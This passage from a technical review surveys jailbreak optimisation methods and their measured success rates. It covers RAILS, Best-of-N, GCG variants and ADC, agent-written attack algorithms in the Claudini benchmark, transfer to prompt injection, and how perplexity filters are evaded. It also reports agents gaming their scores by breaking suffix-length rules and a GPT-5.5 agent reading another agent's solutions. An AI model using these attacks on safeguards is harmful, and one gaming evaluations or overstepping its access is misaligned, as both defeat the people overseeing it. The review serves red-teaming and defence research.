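Individual targets vary widely around these averages. For Llama 2, the standard deviation is as large as the mean, so some targets took a small part of the budget and others took most of it.

The success rates are higher than they would be for the final sequences alone, because Rando and Vaiter scored each run by its best reply. They generated a reply at every step of the search and had another model judge the replies for harmfulness and for coherence with the target. A sequence that worked briefly partway through a run therefore counts, and judging more replies raises the chance that the judge overrates one. An attacker with their own judge could also pick out the best reply, but the rates aren't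 comparable with those of attacks that submit one final prompt.

AdvBench's target openings restate the request, so once a model has written one, the topic is in its own reply, and nothing in the prompt would trigger a refusal. The experiment therefore partly measures how a model continues a forced opening when no request precedes it. Prefilling the same openings after an empty prompt would show how much the junk tokens add to that effect.

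Rando and Vaiter describe the sequences as "natural backdoors" that emerged during training, and cite their very high perplexity as evidence. This evidence is weak because the search draws its replacement tokens uniformly from the vocabulary, which would produce high-perplexity text anyway. The experiment does show that, at least in four small models from 2023 and 2024, the sequences are common enough for an almost unguided search to find them.

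Rando and Vaiter conclude that junking is harder than attacking with a template, since Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached a 100% success rate on Llama 2 and Gemma with far fewer evaluations. The two searches differ in other ways, such as the number of tokens they optimise and the use of self-transfer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in evaluations comes from the template.

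### RAILS and its history of candidates

RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), from Nurlanov and colleagues, falls between these two. It keeps the harmful request but uses no template, and it starts from a meaningless suffix. Each step makes 1,024 randomly changed copies of the current suffix, computes the loss of each from the model's output probabilities, and continues from the copy with the lowest loss.

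With equal computation, this basic search had done about as well as GCG on Llama 2, so gradients gave no detectable advantage there.

Most of RAILS's improvement over GCG comes from testing a varied set of stored candidate suffixes to see which ones elicit harmful replies. The candidates with the lowest loss tend to be near-copies, so if one fails, the rest probably will too. Mixing in candidates from randomly chosen steps raised success at the testing stage from about 78% to 86%. The attack then uses up to 20 of the suffixes that passed.

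With the full procedure, RAILS succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2, 93% to Llama 3, and 100% to Vicuna and two other models. A high success rate therefore doesn't require a template, though a template probably saves many evaluations. On Llama 2, RAILS took an average of 173 steps, or about 177,000 evaluations, to find its first working suffix, while the template-based search used at most 10,000 evaluations per restart. Part of the difference is due to RAILS's large batches, which use 1,024 evaluations per step.

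The junk search needed only about 34,000 evaluations on Llama 2, even though its prompt contained no request. The two methods differ in batch size, length and scoring, so this may mean little. But it would also make sense if a plainly worded harmful request triggers a refusal and so makes the search harder. Readable text helps when it moves the model towards complying, as the template does.

Unlike GCG, RAILS can easily attack several models with different tokenizers, because it adds up losses instead of gradients, and each model can compute its loss from the same text with its own tokenizer. Nurlanov and colleagues optimised suffixes this way on groups of open models, then sent the suffixes to three closed models.

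| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 14.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

They conclude that variety among the source models drives transfer. The Gemini results support this, but the GPT-4 results are less clear, since adding two models to Llama 2 lowered the rate slightly. All the percentages are multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. If so, the difference between 12.2% and 22.0% is only four requests.

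Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than suffixes of 40 to 60, although the longer ones worked best on the source model. This resembles the overfitting that Zou and colleagues saw when they ran GCG for too long. Many suffixes also contained readable fragments that assigned the model a role, imitated code or postponed the real instruction. People had already used these techniques in handwritten jailbreaks, and the search rediscovered them through random changes.

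### Best-of-N sampling

An attacker who sees only the model's text replies has no score to improve, but *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attack can work without one. The method scrambles some letters of a harmful request, capitalises others at random and alters a few characters, while keeping the request legible. It then sends the result to the model and checks whether the reply is harmful. If not, it starts again from the original request with new random changes, for up to N attempts.

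Best-of-N is brute force in the sense used here because no attempt learns from an earlier one. However, it samples only variations of a readable request instead of all possible strings, which makes each attempt far more likely to succeed. In the brute-force cases of Carlini and colleagues, about one string in a million worked. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Best-of-N attack on three open models in *Depth, Not Breadth*, and between 4% and 17% of the individual attempts succeeded.

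Repeating the same request also works to some extent, because chat models usually sample their replies at random. When Luo and Han sent each plain request 5 times, 58% succeeded at least once on Vicuna, but only 7% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. In another test with 80 attempts per request, the shares were 98%, 11% and 9%. Varying the text helps much more. On three closed models, Hughes and colleagues found that 500 varied attempts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as 500 identical ones. Varied attempts still worked at temperature zero, though success rates were 1 to 28 percentage points lower.

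When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again at the normal temperature, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. They found no pattern linking the changes that worked to the content of the request. The attack seems to depend more on sampling many different replies, a few of which are harmful, than on finding a particularly effective misspelling.

### The repeated-sampling formula

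The formula for random draws in the brute-force test also applies to repeated attempts at one request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all N fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A request with p = 0.0005 works once in 2,000 attempts on average. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal, and 100 attempts have only a 4.9% chance of at least one success. That chance rises to 39% with 1,000 attempts and to about 99.3% (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) with 10,000.

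The formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks one refusal in 2,000 as harmful, an attack with 10,000 attempts will appear to succeed on 99.3% of requests. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every reply that their automatic judge flagged. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) shows why this can be necessary. When people checked replies from a small Qwen model, only 14% of those flagged by one automatic judge were really harmful, compared with 79% for another.

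### Why unequal requests give something like a power law

For a single request, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as N grows. Averaged over a whole benchmark, it shrinks much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR) roughly followed

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is near 1, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so that share falls as a power of N.

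Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to some requests being harder to break than others. After N attempts, nearly all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and few of those with p well below 1/N have. Suppose half of the requests have p below 1/10, a quarter below 1/100, an eighth below 1/1,000, and so on. Then about half remain unbroken after 10 attempts and a quarter after 100, and the share keeps halving each time N grows tenfold. This is a power law with exponent b = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3.

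In general, if the density of requests near p = 0 is C × pᵇ⁻¹, the average share of failures for large N is

∫ (1 − p)ᴺ × C pᵇ⁻¹ dp ≈ ∫ e⁻ᴺᵖ × C pᵇ⁻¹ dp ≈ C Γ(b) × N⁻ᵇ

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant for any fixed b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in N implies this kind of density near zero. Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits the account. Every request to it succeeded within the budget, so it had no group of very hard requests to slow the curve, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

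Requests vary so much in difficulty that the average success rate per attempt is misleading. In the test by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 4.28% of individual attempts on Gemma 2 9B succeeded. If every request had been equally hard, 100 attempts per request would have succeeded at least once on 98.7% of them, but the measured figure was 62%.

Biroli disputes the power law. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts per request on two small Qwen models, the exponent b didn't stay constant. For one model it rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 within the first thousand. Biroli's model of the attack, in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a bell curve, predicts such a rise and forecast the results at 10,000 attempts better than a fixed power law did. It also explains why the curve eventually falls steeply. The benchmark has only 400 requests, so the hardest one eventually accounts for nearly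 all the remaining failures, and the chance that every attempt on a single request fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Most of these tests added random noise to the token vectors instead of misspelling the request, although a smaller test with misspellings supported the same model.

The exact curve matters to a developer who can run only a small test. A request that fails 100 times may still have p = 0.005, but a simple estimate would set p to zero and predict that the request never succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. The simple estimate was wrong by 12 percentage points on average. Fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, cut the error to 1.7 points.

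### Measured rates

The original attack and its two replications all used requests from HarmBench.

| Experiment | Model | Attempts per request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10,000 | 89% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10,000 | 78% |
| Hughes and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,000 | 50% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 1,000 | 89–93% |
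| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 88–98% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 89% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 92% |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 62% |

The ranges for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama come from two automatic judges applied to the same attack. Hughes and colleagues counted partial answers as successes if they contained relevant information, reasoning that small pieces could help someone later.

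An attack can sometimes succeed with a hundred attempts per request instead of thousands. With a hundred attempts, GPT-4o complied with 50% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 41%. The whole GPT-4o run cost about $9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of requests when asked once in plain words.

The number of attempts can change which of two attacks looks stronger. Feng and colleagues tested Best-of-N and a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes against GPT-4.1-mini. The trained model did better with one attempt per request, but Best-of-N was ahead by the fifteenth.

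A simple defence can also lower the rates sharply. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues instructed each model to assess the request before answering, 100 attempts succeeded on at most 3% of requests.

None of these experiments included the leading models of 2026, which differ greatly in how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a systematic search for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as techniques that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The search found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with no known universal jailbreak could still comply with some harmful requests after thousands of attempts, so these results don't show how well Best-of-N would work against it.

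### How much search a readable prefix saves

Hughes and colleagues also ran the same random search with and without a readable prefix, which is a cleaner comparison than junking versus the template-based attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix was 100 invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, a method called many-shot jailbreaking. The prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but adding it to Best-of-N cut the attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

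When p is small, the repeated-sampling formula is close to 1 − e⁻ᴺᵖ, which depends only on the product of N and p. The prefix therefore had about the same effect as multiplying every p by 22. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4o write a prefix and revise it based on the target's replies, which raised the final success rate by 27 percentage points.

Computation falls by less than the number of attempts, because the model has to read all 100 exchanges on every attempt. The prefix also has to suit the target model. The method that produced the prefix for Gemini didn't work on the Claude models, so Hughes and colleagues used many-shot jailbreaking on those.

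## Stronger optimisers and attack algorithms written by AI agents

GCG gained little from its gradients on Llama 2. Since 2024, other researchers have changed how the search uses gradients, and several report success on nearly every request to that model. Success rates that close to 100% don't show how much stronger the searches have become or where they still fail. A harder test from 2026, in which AI agents wrote some of the attacks, measures this better.

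### Momentum and merged swaps

GCG computes a new gradient at every step and discards the old one. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, draw up the shortlist of tokens from a running average instead:

m ← μm + (1 − μ)g

Here g is the newest gradient and μ is the weight on the older ones, so μ = 0 gives plain GCG. For single requests to Vicuna, with only 20 steps, the best setting raised the success rate from 75.0% to 76.6%. For a suffix shared by 20 requests, the rate rose more, from 38.1% to 48.6%. The shared search takes the requests in turn, so the running average combines their gradients, whereas plain GCG would follow only the latest. The size of the gain is uncertain because the success rates had standard deviations of 9 and 15 percentage points over the five runs.

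GCG also changes only one token per step, even when its batch contains several good swaps. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduces I-GCG, which ranks the tested swaps by their true loss and merges the best seven one at a time. The first candidate contains the best swap, the next adds the second best, and so on. I-GCG then computes the loss of each merged candidate and keeps the one with the lowest. If two swaps each lower the loss by 0.2 and don't interfere, I-GCG can lower it by 0.4 in one step instead of two. Checking seven more candidates adds little computation to a batch of hundreds.

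On 50 AdvBench requests, I-GCG succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 54% for GCG. I-GCG makes three changes to GCG, and each raised the success rate on its own. Merging swaps raised it to 72%. Using a target opening in which the model also calls its own output harmful raised it to 82%, but nearly doubled the average number of steps. Starting from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 68% and cut the average from 510 steps to 64.

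### Better guesses about each swap

GCG needs a large batch because its linear estimate of each swap's effect is unreliable. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, tried to correct the gradient itself. Each block of a language model adds something to its input and passes on the sum:

z′ = z + R(z)

The gradient therefore flows back along two paths, one directly through z and one through R. In Llama 2, the two contributions pointed in opposing directions in most blocks and partly cancelled. Halving the contribution from R raised the share of searches that produced the exact target opening from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate from 38% to 62%. Reducing the direct contribution instead lowered both figures to zero. With a second technique adapted from image attacks, the exact opening appeared 87% of the time but the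 attack succeeded only 68% of the time, so again, producing the opening did not always lead to the answer.

TAO-Attack keeps the ordinary gradient and changes how the search ranks tokens. GCG in effect scores a replacement by

−g · (e_v − e_i)

where e_i is the vector of the current token and e_v that of the replacement. This score mixes direction with distance. Suppose the loss falls fastest in the direction (1, 0), and two tokens lie at (3, 4) and (2, 0.5) from the current one. They score 3 and 2, so GCG prefers the first, although reaching it means moving further sideways than downhill. The cosines of their angles to the downhill direction are 0.6 and 0.97. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, first shortlist the tokens with the highest cosines, then sample from the shortlist in favour of high scores. This removes sideways moves, but it doesn't prevent a move in the right direction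 from going too far.

The attack also changes the loss. At first it penalises refusals that come after the target opening:

−log p(T | x) + 0.2 × log p(r | x, T)

where T is the target opening and r is a refusal that the model gave earlier. Once the model produces the opening, the search penalises the harmless text that followed it, to push the model towards some other continuation.

This second change matters more. On Llama 2, the new ranking raised success from 55% to 65%, while adding the refusal penalty and dropping I-GCG's target wording raised it to 100%. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 5%, so the test may have had only 20 requests, in which case the new ranking gained only two. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues gave both attacks the same fixed starting suffix instead of one that had already worked. On Llama 2, TAO-Attack reached 92%, compared with 68% for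 I-GCG, and needed about half as many steps.

### Searching among blends of tokens

GBDA's blends of tokens often stopped working when the attack turned them into real tokens at the end. Two methods from 2024 keep the blends close to real text throughout.

The first is projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) adapted it to tokens in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. Each position in the suffix holds a set of non-negative weights over the vocabulary that add up to one. A gradient step breaks these rules, so the attack moves to the nearest set of weights that obeys them. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every weight and replacing any negative result with zero. If a step produces weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.05, subtracting 0.1 gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which removes the third token from the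 blend.

A second correction limits how mixed the blend may be, measured by

1 − Σ pᵢ²

which is 0 for a single token, 0.48 for weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and close to 1 for an even blend of thousands. In one example, the two corrections cut the tokens in play from about 65,000 per position to about ten. After every step, the attack also takes the heaviest token at each position, computes the true loss of that text and remembers the best text so far.

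With one minute per request on Vicuna, this attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. It matched GCG's results up to ten times faster. However, Geisler and colleagues tried 128 settings for their own method and describe no such tuning for GCG. They also found that the search could run for many steps without improving its best real text, even as the blend improved.

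Adaptive Dense-to-Sparse Constrained Optimization (ADC), from Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, ties the limit to the attack's progress. Each position may keep S tokens, where

S = exp(number of target tokens the model still gets wrong)

With ten wrong, S is about 22,000, which barely restricts Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000. With three wrong, S is 20. With one wrong, it is 2.7, so in a suffix of 20 tokens the attack lets 14 randomly chosen positions keep three tokens and the other six keep two. With none wrong, S is 1, so each position keeps one token and the blend has become real text. On Llama 2, this adaptive limit gave a success rate of 96%, against 29%, 62% and 0% for constant limits of one, two and three tokens.

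ADC runs 16 searches in parallel from different random starts. Its progress slows when the loss is low because its steps stay large, so Hu and colleagues also tried a version that runs eight searches, then 100 steps of GCG from the best result. In the table's comparison, neither version uses more computation than a standard GCG run.

| Method | Harmful requests, Llama 2 | Exact strings, Llama 2 | Exact strings, Vicuna |
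|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.8% | 41.3% | 90.6% |
| ADC | 96.2% | 32.6% | 99.0% |
| ADC, then GCG | 96.5% | 75.4% | 100.0% |

ADC alone was worse than GCG at making Llama 2 output exact strings, even though it nearly always got the model to comply with requests. Combining ADC with GCG succeeded on 26.5% of requests to R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG suffixes, while GCG alone succeeded on none.

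Searching from several starting points helps other methods derived from GCG too. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) run many short searches and continue only the promising ones. They report higher success rates in less time for several of these methods.

### A common test with random targets

The results so far come from different requests, judges, starting points and amounts of tuning. *Claudini*, first released in March 2026 and later revised, compares 33 published methods on the same task with the same amount of computation. Each method must make a model output a target sequence of ten random tokens, using a prompt of 15 tokens that the method can choose freely and no other text. The comparison covers only the search, because it leaves out the parts of each method that help only with jailbreaks, such as written templates, judges and penalties on refusals.

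As in the brute-force cases of 2023, a solution should exist whether or not any attack finds it. Here, that is because the input has room for an instruction to repeat the target. Brute force could not have supplied such targets, since a vocabulary of 150,000 allows about 6 × 10⁵¹ sequences of ten tokens. The new test is easier in one way, because no fixed passage separates the attacker's text from the reply. It also measures partial progress by recording the loss, whereas the 2023 test counted only complete solutions.

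Each search could use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. That is enough, by the paper's formula, for roughly 285,000 forward passes of a seven-billion-parameter model on 25 tokens, slightly more than the number of candidates in a standard GCG run.

The paper's formula sums the loss over the target tokens, but its pseudocode averages it, and the reported figures make sense only as averages. Guessing uniformly among 150,000 tokens gives a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 summed over ten tokens. The weakest of the 33 methods has an average loss below 18 across five models, which would be implausibly good if the losses were sums.

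ARCA and GBDA, the attacks from the 2023 test, averaged 7.1 and 11.0 with their original settings. GCG averaged 4.43, projected gradient descent 4.44 and ADC 4.47, so the large advantages that projected gradient descent and ADC had shown over GCG disappeared on this task. Momentum (3.85), merged swaps (3.88), TAO-Attack's ranking (3.26) and the gradient correction from Li and colleagues (3.23) all helped. But tuning alone also brought GCG to 3.26, so some of the published improvements may be no larger than those from good tuning.

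Searches without gradients did far worse. RAILS averaged 13.0 and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues averaged 12.3, no better than uniform guessing. Gradients evidently help when the target is arbitrary. An agreeable opening is much easier to reach, which may be why RAILS could match GCG without gradients.

### An agent that writes optimisers

The researchers then had AI agents write new methods. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It started with the code and results of the earlier methods and repeated four operations:

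1. It read the existing methods and their results.
2. It wrote a new optimiser as a program.
3. It ran the optimiser on the training targets, under the fixed computing budget.
4. It studied the result and chose what to try next.

Claude never wrote an attack string itself. It ran 100 experiments, first on Qwen 2.5 7B, then on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, changing models when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, to tune 25 of the earlier methods, with 100 trials for each on Qwen. They scored everything on random targets that the agents had not seen.

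The table gives the losses on Qwen. The probabilities in it are exp(−loss) for one token and exp(−10 × loss) for all ten.

| Method | Average loss | Chance of each target token | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method, untuned | 4.02 | 1.8% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| The same method, tuned | 2.45 | 8.6% | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Best method by GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 12% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Best method by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 77% | 7% |
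| Best method by Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 | 79% | 9% |

The strongest earlier method is the gradient correction by Li and colleagues. Kimi K2.6 is a Chinese open-weight model. A drop in loss from 2.45 to 0.26 raises the chance of producing the whole target by a factor of about three billion. For most targets the chance was probably better than the 7% implied by the average loss, because losses vary widely and can't fall below zero, so a few hard targets must be raising the average.

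Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a better solution by copying the target into the starting text. This lowered the loss to 0.04, equivalent to a 67% chance of producing all ten target tokens. The researchers excluded this method because it isn't a better optimiser, but it confirms that very good solutions exist on Qwen and that even the best general search usually fails to find them.

### Results on other models

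The agents' advantage was largest on Qwen. The next table gives average losses on five models, including two that Claude's experiments did not use, Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Llama 3 (eight billion).

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCA | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 | 7.11 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
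| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| Li and colleagues, best tuned version | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Best method by Claude | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

Claude's method has the best average in the table and did well on Llama 3, which was not used to develop it. But tuned GCG clearly beat it on Llama 2, even though Claude had run 44 of its experiments on that model and Optuna had tuned GCG only on Qwen. Untuned ADC was far ahead on Gemma 2, and even ARCA did better than untuned GCG on both Gemma models. A tester who runs only one optimiser, even one with a good average, can therefore miss solutions that an older one would find.

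The best loss on Llama 2 is still 3.05, which corresponds to a chance of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of producing all ten tokens. If Llama 2 can repeat ten random tokens, as Qwen can, then solutions exist and every search in the comparison fell far short of them. Yet ADC and TAO-Attack made over 90% of harmful requests succeed on Llama 2. These attacks needed only an agreeable opening, which a great many suffixes can produce, so a search that does poorly on random targets can still jailbreak the model.

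### Where the agents' ideas came from

Claude's winning method combines two published ideas from 2024, ADC and the gradient correction by Li and colleagues. Claude first combined them in its sixth experiment, which already beat Optuna's best result, and spent most of its later experiments adjusting settings. Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination, with a different learning rate, number of starts and strength of correction. Other combinations of published ideas often failed. For example, when Claude applied the gradient correction to projected gradient descent instead of ADC, the loss on the training targets was 8.66.

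*Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithms. The newest ideas were ways to escape when a search gets stuck, such as replacing a few tokens at random after a set number of steps without improvement.

The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. With only GCG and internet access, Claude's best loss on the training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. In the restricted run, Claude found another published method online, which uses a small model to screen candidates for a larger one, and downloaded a small model to do this. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

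Agents also raised their scores without improving the search. In one run, after about 95 versions, Claude began looking for lucky random seeds and starting each search from the previous best suffix. It also made the suffix longer than the rules allowed. These tricks cut the training loss sharply but did not help on held-out requests. In the restricted run, the GPT-5.5 agent noticed that a Claude agent was using the same processors, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Anyone who relies on agents for such work needs a final test that the agents can't see, and someone to review what the agents did.

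### From random tokens to prompt injection

The agents' methods also worked on a task they had not been written for: prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, a family of Llama models that Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. For each of 50 harmless user instructions, the researchers put an injected command and a 20-token suffix in the data. They counted an attack as successful if the model replied with one chosen word instead of following the user's instruction.

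On the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, Claude's and Kimi's best methods succeeded every time. GPT-5.5's best method reached 92%, and the best earlier method, after tuning, reached 82%. On the eight-billion-parameter version, Kimi's method reached 92% and Claude's 84%. The algorithms transferred from other models, but they searched for new suffixes using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients. That search requires access to the weights, and the result does not show that suffixes found on other models would work.

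The first version of *Claudini* put the best earlier method at 56% on the larger model, but the revised version puts it at 82%. This reduces the agents' lead from 44 percentage points to 18.

A real attack would also face obstacles that this test left out. The search worked directly on token numbers and didn't check whether the suffix would keep the same tokens when sent as text. Hofer and colleagues require every candidate to pass that check. Making a model print one word is also easier than making an agent send an email. Many of the suffixes contained readable pieces of instructions, much like those RAILS produced, even though the search didn't favour readable text.

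The agents' methods also did better than all the earlier ones at getting harmful requests past an open-weight guard classifier.

### Agents as a test for defences

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand attacks developed this way before its claims of robustness are believed. A research group could probably afford this, since each run used five A100 processors and an ordinary subscription costing $20 to $200, although the final tests needed larger machines. The paper treats its results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, because the agents could learn only from complete attack runs, whereas a human researcher would look at what goes wrong partway through.

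Agents find other parts of the work harder than improving a score. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) asked them to break published defences against adversarial examples on their own. The strongest group of agents broke 87% of the defences written as exercises but only 37% of those with real research code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises, close to the newer Opus 4's 79%, but only 13% of the real defences, compared with Opus 4's 30%. In Claudini, the researchers had already done much of this harder work by collecting the earlier attacks in one library and writing a program to score new ones.

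A successful attack by an agent is strong evidence against a defence, however the agent came up with it. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the agent may have missed a stronger one. On Llama 2, a capable agent ran a hundred experiments and produced a worse optimiser than GCG with tuned settings, so testers should also run the tuned older attacks.

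## Defences that filter, alter or certify the prompt

A suffix from an unconstrained token search has weaknesses that a defender can exploit without retraining the model. It reads as gibberish, it often stops working when a few of its characters change, and it forms a block next to a request that the model would refuse without it. Perplexity filters reject the gibberish. Paraphrasing, retokenisation and SmoothLLM disrupt the suffix by altering the prompt, while erase-and-check deletes tokens until only the request is left. Readable jailbreaks mostly lack these weaknesses, and an attacker can also make a token search avoid gibberish.

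### Perplexity filters

A month after GCG appeared, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used it to generate 1,407 attack prompts on Vicuna. They measured how odd each prompt looks by computing its perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. The lowest scores came from prompts that still ended in the row of exclamation marks the search starts from, which is easy to predict and doesn't work as an attack.

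A perplexity threshold of 1,000 would catch most of these attacks, but it would also block honest users. Among about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, and the causes included code, mathematics, spelling mistakes and languages other than English. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), adding a second "d" to the end of "This film is good" raises GPT-2's perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

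GCG prompts are longer than that, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. On held-out data it caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks. It caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexity resembled that of ordinary text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports the same pattern for prompt injection. A perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search that produces unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produces readable text.

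Measuring perplexity over the whole prompt can also hide an adversarial suffix. Suppose 180 tokens of ordinary text have an average negative log-probability of 3, which is a perplexity of 20, and 20 suffix tokens average 9. The whole prompt then averages 3.6, a perplexity of only 37, while a window of ten suffix tokens has a perplexity of exp(9), or about 8,100.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of score. Their windowed filter split the prompt into chunks of ten tokens and rejected it if any chunk's score exceeded the threshold. They set each threshold at the highest score among AdvBench's plain requests, so that all of those would pass. On five open models, at most 1% of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter and none passed the windowed one. But the whole-prompt filter rejected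 an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter rejected an average of 9%, with 16% on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues considered this too many for a filter that simply blocks prompts, and suggested passing suspicious ones to a second defence instead.

Some later detectors compute perplexity with the protected model, which adds little computation because that model computes token probabilities anyway. Others use a separate model. *LatentBreak* (2025) notes that a suffix is easier to distinguish from ordinary text with some models than with others. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* flags individual tokens instead of fixed windows, based on each token's own probability and its neighbours.

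Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, replaced the neural network with a table of how often each pair of tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. The probability of token b after token a is then roughly

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

with a small correction for pairs that never occur. The filter computes perplexity over a sliding window of eight tokens. Its threshold, 38,276, lets through 99.9% of real text from the same sources.

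That figure holds for a corpus that is officially all English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests, the filter, with the same threshold, rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29% in German and 69% in Finnish. They attribute the difference to some languages having many word forms, but Russian also has many, and the filter rejected only 1% of the requests in Russian.

### Attacks that also optimise fluency

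An attacker who knows about a perplexity filter can search for a suffix that passes it. Jain and colleagues tried this by adding perplexity to GCG's loss:

L = (1 − w) × L_target + w × L_perplexity

With a weight of w = 0.1, nearly every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Larger weights made the attack useless. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that filters might protect language models better than they had protected image classifiers, because text optimisers are poor at meeting two goals at once. They added that better optimisers could change this.

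A search that optimises a weighted sum of fluency and attack success can trade one for the other, and so end with text that is neither fluent enough nor effective. Boreiko and colleagues instead required every swap to pass the filter. Their version of GCG picks the best swap among those the filter would accept. They changed the template-based random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues in a similar way. It draws new tokens from the 100,000 most common token pairs and keeps a swap only if it lowers the loss and passes the filter. The table gives success rates on 300 HarmBench requests.

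| Model | GCG, no filter | Adapted GCG, with filter | Random search, no filter | Adapted random search, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 24% | 82% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 7% | 97% | 96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 60% | 98% | 95% |
| Average of ten models | 28% | 24% | 89% | 82% |

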